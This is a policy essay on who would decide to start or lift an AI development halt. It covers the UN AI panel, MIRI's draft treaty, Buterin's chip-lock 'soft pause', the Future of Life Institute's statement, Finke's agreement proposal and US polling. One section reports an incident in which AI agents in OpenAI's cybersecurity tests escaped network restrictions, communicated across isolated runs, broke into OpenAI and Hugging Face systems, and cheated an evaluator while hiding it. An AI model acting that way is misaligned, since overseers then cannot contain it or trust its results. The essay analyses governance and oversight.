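The UN panel defined AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored "designed to operate" in 2024, but the UN panel's definition omits that phrase and any mention of objectives.

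Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the definition into policies that treat harm as something AI does by itself. But a liability law has to identify a company that can pay. Salvaggio also thinks the definition reflects Bengio's concern about AI acting in ways its designers did not expect, and argues that such warnings work as free advertising for the industry.

The criticism of the wording is stronger than the explanation for it. The OECD had removed "human-defined" almost two years before the panel existed, so the change can be explained without Bengio's views. Despite the definition, the panel also held people responsible elsewhere in the same report, which, as Salvaggio acknowledges, describes design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm in one area. Still, the panel could easily add to the definition that people design these systems and choose what to train them for.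 No member would have to give up a scientific finding, and a minister who read only the definition would be less likely to be misled.

### A fast finding on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The panel may also publish "thematic briefs" between its annual reports, and released the first on 21 September 2026. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and broken into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

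The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its main conclusion was that stopping these agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones. The immediate lesson was that basic security precautions had been overlooked. But the panel was more worried about a problem that better passwords would not fix. In its view, the way developers now train agents can leave them with aims that nobody gave them, and they may then disobey safety instructions they have understood and hide their actions.

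The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen, but it also refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign of safety, according to its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel made no recommendations, but described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with similar problems, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

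This is useful to a government that wants to know what went wrong. It would be much less useful to one that had agreed to halt AI development if the annual chance of catastrophe passed 2 percent. Two months after one of the clearest warnings so far, the panel's 40 experts gave no number to compare with that threshold. They may have been right not to invent one, but a halt that depends on a probability can't work unless somebody estimates it.

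The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the independent testing group METR, and wider research. Governments did not review the text, and the UN had no power to approve or change it. Oweke writes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel published this brief as an "advance unedited version".

In its defence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI marked the brief as provisional. On the brief's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel promises to post updated versions and keep a list of the earlier ones. That is better than the WHO's quiet edit of its web page on airborne spread. Three rounds of review might also have delayed the brief until after companies had trained their next generation of agents.

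The risk is that a panel's boldest claims will spread most widely. The press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a large claim to draw mainly from one incident. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News report, then opened by saying that current "firewalls" were unravelling, which the panel had not claimed. The press release also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the UN's term for states acting together against threats to peace. Government delegates reviewing the text would probably have argued at length over that phrase. They might have weakened a justified warning or asked what evidence supported it.

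### The proposal for NeurIPS

In *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy* (2025), AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani argues that there are ways to produce evidence about AI and, more recently, to summarise it, but no proper way to establish what researchers agree on. The paper proposes that scientists take on this task themselves, led by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which would start with small trials that borrow from the IPCC.

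Bommasani expects critics to object that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is outside the conference's role. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because measuring the disagreement would itself be informative. Suppose the conference asked a thousand researchers whether current methods could keep a much more capable system under control, and 70 percent said no. A minister who saw that result would know more than one who had read only that "experts disagree". Anderson's method for judging experts depends on this kind of information.

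NeurIPS could more easily be independent of governments than of companies, which sponsor the conference and employ many of its attendees. Machine-learning researchers are also not experts on everything a halt would affect, such as hospitals or trade. Developing countries, which fought for more influence over the UN panel, would have no formal role at all. NeurIPS could add a good measure of technical opinion to the other two bodies, but it would be a poor replacement for them.

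### What the two bodies gained and lost by avoiding approval

Both bodies gained speed. The UN panel produced a report in three months, while the IPCC's members still have not agreed on a timetable after nearly three years.

The UN panel could also be blunt. It reported that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. In 2014, governments approving an IPCC summary cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, and they might well have cut this comparison too if the panel had needed their approval. The American delegation would have been even less likely to approve a brief that named OpenAI in its title.

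The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the findings, as governments do to some extent when they approve an IPCC summary. The United States never approved any of the UN panel's work, so it can dismiss all of it without contradicting itself. *Time* reported that the United States also declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. An approval process might not have secured US support for either, since the United States has announced its withdrawal from the IPCC after decades of approving its summaries.

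The UN panel also gave up the IPCC's open review of drafts, which it could have kept without also requiring governments to approve the report. The International AI Safety Report uses outside reviewers and government nominees without giving either a veto. The UN panel described its first report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of that consultation was to come after publication. For its 2027 report, the panel could invite written comments from governments, companies and scientists, publish them with its replies, and still decide every sentence itself.

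The panel's independence from governments may depend on its lack of power. States could let 40 experts write what they liked because their findings don't automatically lead to action. If a finding could shut down a country's largest companies, as under some proposals for an AI halt, governments would have a strong reason to demand the plenary, nominations and veto that they left out in 2025.

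## Who would decide an AI halt under current proposals

A plan for an AI halt has to specify who makes the trigger decision, which starts the halt, and who makes the lifting decision, which relaxes or ends it. It also needs a rule for what happens when nobody decides, because governments that disagree often decide nothing, as with the IPCC's timetable. Depending on that rule, a deadlock could keep AI development going or keep it stopped.

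### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty under which a halt could last for decades.

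The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a new model. Anyone could use up to 10^22 operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros), which would take about a week on 16 specialised AI chips worth about $500,000 in total. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval. Above 10^24, training would be illegal. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that upper limit, so the treaty would stop companies from training models as large as some they already had.

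An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A technical body would inspect data centres, test models and work out the detailed rules. The council would appoint the technical body's Director-General to a four-year term and could end that term early.

The halt would begin when the treaty took effect, so governments would make the main trigger decision by joining. The technical body could then tighten the halt in two ways:

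- If its tests revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, it could pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it judged them safe.
- If waiting would endanger security, the Director-General could change the limits at once. The change would last thirty days and would then need the council's approval, which either the United States or China could refuse.

Governments would also decide when to lift the halt. The treaty has no end date, and only the council could amend it. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt, including years of success in safety research and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. But the articles on revising and ending the treaty don't include these conditions, so the council could keep the halt in place even if experts thought lifting it was safe. If the United States and China disagreed, the halt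 would continue.

Other countries would have much less say. They could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore their suggestions, and its own amendments would bind every party. A laboratory in Brazil that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, every party can vote on tighter limits. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act faster, and they expect it to grow.

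The technical body could also loosen the halt a little without the council's active support, by allowing larger training runs for uses that the Director-General considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. The United States or China could veto these exemptions. If the council did not act, exemptions would therefore stay in place, but emergency restrictions would end.

### An alarm from day 0 to day 31

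In a hypothetical case under these rules, a company in Arizona is training a model with 5 × 10^23 operations, and inspectors from both countries have approved the run.

| Day | What happens | Upper limit on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technical body tests an unfinished version of the model and finds that it can greatly improve its own training methods. It pauses this run and all similar ones. The Director-General cuts the upper limit to a tenth. | 10^23 |
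| 3 | The company disputes the test, and American officials ask for the results. | 10^23 |
| 10 | The United States suspects that a hidden Chinese data centre is training a similar model and requests an inspection. China objects, so the council lacks the consensus it needs. | 10^23 |
| 21 | The technical body repeats the test and gets the same result, but its specialists disagree about how dangerous the model is. | 10^23 |
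| 30 | The council meets. China wants to keep the lower limit, and the United States does not. | 10^23 |
| 31 | The emergency change has lapsed. | 10^24 |

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Cutting the computing limit to a tenth of its previous level would offset about two years of that progress, but one government could undo the cut by withholding its approval.

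The original limit would return on day 31, so companies still could not train whatever they liked. The Arizona run would also stay paused, because pause orders have no expiry date. But the United States could have vetoed the pause on day 1, because each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The draft is less clear on whether a member could also veto an emergency limit during its first thirty days, or whether the Director-General could announce the same limit again on day 31.

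China could also prolong the halt by having its inspectors refuse to approve any new run above 10^22 operations, anywhere in the world. American inspectors could do the same in return, and the deadlock could stop more projects than the Director-General's emergency limit had. The two governments would then have decided what came of the scientists' warning.

The alarm could also have consequences outside the council. The Director-General may publish test results if that might reduce the chance of human extinction, and a veto could not undo the publication. The treaty also lets any party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. These are meant as a last resort and include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. A government could therefore use the experts' warning as a reason to bomb a project that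 the experts had no power to stop. The council would review each action, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

The technical body could pause training but not the use of finished models. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft when existing models did not seem capable of much dangerous research, and they warn that controlling finished models would take more invasive measures. A year later, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during tests. If governments agreed on a halt now, it would probably also have to include the power to switch off finished models.

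### The soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests in *d/acc* (2025) building a lock into every industrial AI chip, but not into consumer devices. The chip would stop working unless it received new signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so nobody could exempt an army or a favoured company. The aim is to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

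Under Buterin's proposal, any one of the three bodies could trigger a pause by refusing to sign, but all three would have to sign again to lift it. If nobody did anything, the chips would stop within about a week, leaving people without most of their AI. Under the WHO's rules, inaction instead leaves people exposed to the outbreak, because there is no alarm unless the Director-General declares a PHEIC, and borders and schools stay open if governments ignore the declaration.

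The soft pause would therefore be good at catching a danger that only one body had noticed, but bad at avoiding false alarms. Suppose each body has a 1 percent chance of failing to sign in any week for a bad reason, such as a computer fault, a strike or a quarrel over its budget. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 156 signatures (3 × 52) arrive in a year is 0.99^156, or about 21 percent, so the chips would probably stop by accident at least once a year. If any two signatures were enough, the yearly chance of an accidental stop would fall to about 1.5 percent, but two complacent bodies could then overrule one that had correctly seen a danger.

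Buterin gives the WHO's long failure to acknowledge airborne spread as an example of what can go wrong when a central authority decides what is true. Three locks would give some protection against that kind of mistake, because a body that wrongly thought AI safe could not keep the chips running by itself. But they would not protect against a body that was slow to admit a danger had passed. The WHO took almost 21 months to put the word "airborne" on its web page. A similar delay by a signing body could keep the chips off for most of the two years Buterin has in mind, or longer.

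The proposal does not name the three bodies or explain who would choose their leaders. Buterin would rather make people legally liable for the harm their AI causes, and offers the lock in case liability proves too weak. The lock would also work only temporarily, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

### Conditions for lifting a halt

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a short public statement on superintelligence (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*). The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and deals mainly with how that ban should end. The ban would stay in place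 at least until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it (full text: Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

The statement makes these conditions necessary for ending the ban, but not sufficient. It also does not specify who would start the ban, measure the consensus or find out what the public wants. The ban would continue unless someone established that both conditions had been met. It would be unfair to judge the statement as a treaty, though, because it is one sentence long and its introduction, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, presents it as a way to publicize how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

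Asking for both scientific and public agreement fits Christiano's proposed division of labour, in which experts judge the means and citizens choose the aims. For example, citizens might reasonably reject a perfectly controllable machine because it would take most of their jobs. But the statement does not specify whose agreement counts. If 70 percent of Indians wanted superintelligence and 70 percent of Americans did not, someone would have to decide whether that amounted to public support.

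In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looks more closely at the decision to lift a halt. None of the earlier agreements Finke reviewed, on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, defined the success that would end the agreement. They mostly dealt with how a dissatisfied state could leave.

One solution would be for governments to appoint a council of AI safety experts and lift the halt when the council approved. They might ask it how likely human extinction would be over the next 25 years with and without the halt. Finke gives two reasons why a government might reject the council's answer. It might weigh the dangers differently, perhaps worrying more about mass unemployment, or it might agree about the dangers but want to take more or less risk. The two experts in the threshold calculation disagreed in the same way. A government that foresaw such a disagreement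 might refuse to join, because the council would limit its sovereignty.

Governments could instead ask the experts narrower questions, such as whether anyone has proved that a system cannot produce certain kinds of harmful output. But even a narrow test can mislead. In one that Finke describes, people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that had relied on the earlier result would have lifted the halt too soon.

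Finke recommends a five-year limit on computing. During that time, the member states would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. Governments would have to agree to the conditions, so they would still choose how much risk to accept, much as they do under the drug and ozone treaties. But the organisation's experts would then decide whether developers and states had met the conditions.

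A state could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose that period because builders have completed a very large data centre in about four months, so a member could respond if an outsider started to catch up.

If governments could not agree on the conditions, the halt would end unless they agreed to extend it for two more years. This is a weakness, because a government that wanted to resume development would only have to keep refusing to agree, even if the danger was as great as ever. MIRI's draft has the opposite weakness, because the United States or China could keep the halt going long after the danger had passed.

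| Proposal | Who starts or tightens the halt | Who lifts it | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's main halt | Governments, by joining | The US and China together | The halt continues |
| MIRI's emergency limit | The Director-General | No decision needed after thirty days | The old limit returns |
| MIRI's pause order | The technical body | The technical body, or the US or China by veto | The pause continues |
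| Soft pause | Any one of three bodies | All three bodies together | Most AI chips stop within about a week |
| Superintelligence statement | Not specified | Not specified, but only after scientific consensus and public support | The ban continues |
| Finke's agreement | Governments, by joining | Governments agree on the conditions, and an organisation judges whether they are met | The halt ends after five years |

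### Who counts as an expert, and what counts as consensus

The superintelligence statement and MIRI's suggested conditions both rely on scientific consensus, but neither defines it. The number of people whose agreement would count could vary widely depending on the definition. When Scher and colleagues estimated how many people a ban on research might affect, their figures were about 5,000 researchers at leading AI companies, about 70,000 people who attend the top conferences, and millions more who know the basics.

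Company researchers know the newest systems best, but they have the financial ties that trouble critics of the UN panel. Conference attendees include more outsiders, though a specialist in image recognition may know little about controlling an AI agent. Safety researchers study control directly, but many chose the field because they already thought AI was dangerous. None of these groups has special knowledge of mass unemployment or of how a halt would affect relations between nuclear powers.

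How much researchers agree also depends on the question. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. One could conclude that most respondents considered disaster fairly unlikely, or that more than a third saw a danger that nobody would accept from a bridge or a nuclear plant.

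The outcome depends even more on which side has to show a consensus. Suppose experts are evenly split on whether superintelligence would be safe. Development continues if a halt can start only when they agree that there is a danger, but a halt already in force continues if it can end only when they agree that there is none. Their expertise does not settle which rule to choose.

A consensus that superintelligence is safe might be especially hard to reach during a halt. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest control problems to appear only in very capable systems, which their treaty would ban anyone from building. Researchers could succeed for years with weaker systems and still not know whether their methods would work on stronger ones. A single project under international supervision, another of MIRI's suggested conditions, might test those methods on stronger systems, but starting it would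 already mean relaxing the halt.

Finke proposes surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks they see and the best ways to deal with them. Finke expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks views will converge as the risks become more apparent. Until they do, if a rule requires consensus, whoever chose the rule has mostly made the decision.

### Whom Americans trust to decide about AI

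In polls, Americans tend to prefer scientists to politicians and companies, though their answers depend heavily on the options they are given. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey by the research organisation RAND. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains a poll that the Future of Life Institute published. Two sources cover 2026: Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) and The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), which reports a Pew survey.

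| Date | US adults | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | 2,000 | As AI grows more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate" it? | "None of the above" came first, followed by multinational and public-private partnerships | Sargent and colleagues |
| 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 | "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific organisations and national regulatory agencies ranked highest | Bryson Gillette |
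| June 2026 | More than 1,500 | Trust in different groups to make decisions about AI | Independent scientists 54%, state governments 41%, Congress 36% | Washington AI Network |
| 2026 | 5,119 | Trust in government to regulate AI, and in companies | 67% distrust government, 59% distrust companies | The Next Web |

The RAND list included governments, companies and partnerships, but no scientific body. Respondents who wanted scientists in charge had to pick another answer, perhaps "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" as having no opinion, but respondents could just as well have chosen it because they distrusted every option.

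Respondents' choices also varied with their worries. They rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI on a ten-point scale, and each extra point was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". For concern about China leading in AI, each extra point was associated with about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the US government. The public might therefore accept an international body if it feared AI, but prefer its own government if it feared China.

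In the Bryson Gillette poll, about half of adults chose either an international or an independent scientific organisation from the list, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Respondents who knew the most about current AI ranked both kinds above every other option, while those who knew the least ranked technology companies first.

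In its best-known figure from this poll, the institute reported that 64 percent of Americans think superhuman AI should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe, or should never exist. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the breakdown. 30 percent chose "never", and 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. That answer did not specify who would confirm this. The poll shows broad caution, but not that 64 percent want scientists to decide whether to lift a halt.

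More recent polls show strong demand for control of AI and little confidence in those who would provide it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies in September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten consider it very or extremely important for the US government to keep AI under human control. Many of them evidently do not trust the government to do this. Scientists may owe some of their popularity to the public's low opinion of the alternatives.

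CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not end it, so scientists who ordered a halt could lose some of their popularity, as the CDC did when people thought politics had influenced its advice. The parties already differ on whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), although AI is not yet a polarised issue.

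These polls covered only the United States, and the RAND and Bryson Gillette questions did not mention that an international body might overrule the American government. As with the WHO, people may like the idea of expert control much less once it conflicts with their own country's laws.

### The case for letting scientists decide

Scientists could act much faster than governments. Parties to the ozone treaty normally need at least a year to tighten a limit, and AI companies can release several new models in that time. In the invented alarm, the Director-General acts on the day of the test. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when training will produce a dangerous ability, and a system that escaped human control might leave no chance to correct a late decision.

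A critic could reply that the need for speed justifies giving experts power only briefly. A fire officer can clear a building at once without deciding whether it should reopen. Thirty days of expert control would give governments time to study the evidence and take over the decision. But governments do not always use such time, and most wasted the month after the WHO's alarm in 2020.

One remedy would be to reverse the rule for day 31, so that the emergency limit stayed in force unless the United States and China both voted to end it. But a government that cannot veto a decision may still be able to disable the body that makes it. World Trade Organization rulings on trade disputes stand unless every member agrees to reject them, and this similar rule worked fairly well until the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges. Since the end of 2019, a government that loses a case has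 been able to stall the ruling by appealing to a court that has too few judges to hear it.

Scientists might also be better at resisting national rivalry. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That gives an American president a reason to doubt any warning that would require stopping. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, although some AI company leaders have asked for one. Neither government could easily dismiss a joint finding by American and Chinese specialists as a trick by the other, and if the finding bound both countries at the same moment, neither would have to stop first.

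This works only if the specialists can disagree with their own governments. On the WHO's mission to Wuhan, the conclusions had to be unanimous, so the Chinese scientists could veto them. Job security would help. Under MIRI's draft, for example, the United States and China would probably each need the other's consent to dismiss the Director-General. But a fixed term does little to protect a scientist whose family lives under a government that punishes dissent.

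### The case against letting scientists decide

Scientists disagree widely about the danger, and even the UN's panel declined to quantify it. It would be hard to tell thousands of people to stop work because of a forecast that many qualified researchers reject.

Scher and colleagues reply that the exact figure hardly matters, because even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far higher than any risk governments accept in other areas. That should persuade anyone who accepts a figure near 10 percent, but not someone who thinks the chance is one in a million. A better answer is that ministers would face the same uncertainty with less knowledge than the experts. The disagreement gives governments a reason to decide in advance how much risk to accept, but not to prefer their own forecasts.

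Experts can also have conflicts of interest. Some have shares in the companies that a halt would close. Inspectors and safety researchers would also come to depend on a long halt for their jobs. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet, on paper, the conditions for lifting a halt, and warns that others may try to keep it in place after AI has become safe. Public declarations of interest and published reasons for each decision would make such bias easier to spot. Politicians have interests too, such as winning the next election, so bias alone is not a reason to choose them over scientists.

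The harm to people who never agreed to a halt is harder to justify. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful AI and hurt industry and financial markets, and that its monitoring of chips and researchers would create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. A patient in Kenya might die waiting for a medicine that better AI would have found, and neither she nor her government would have a vote on MIRI's council.

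The usual reply is that nobody asked the patient about the danger either. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, complains in Hardin's article that the companies building these systems have never asked humanity for permission. Like Brennan's argument about incompetent rulers, this supports having some kind of halt more than it supports letting scientists order one. The patient's government can at least claim to represent her, and if it joined an agreement like Finke's, it would have a say in the conditions for lifting the halt. Under the soft pause, an organisation she had never heard of could shut down the AI her hospital relied on and keep it off without asking her government.
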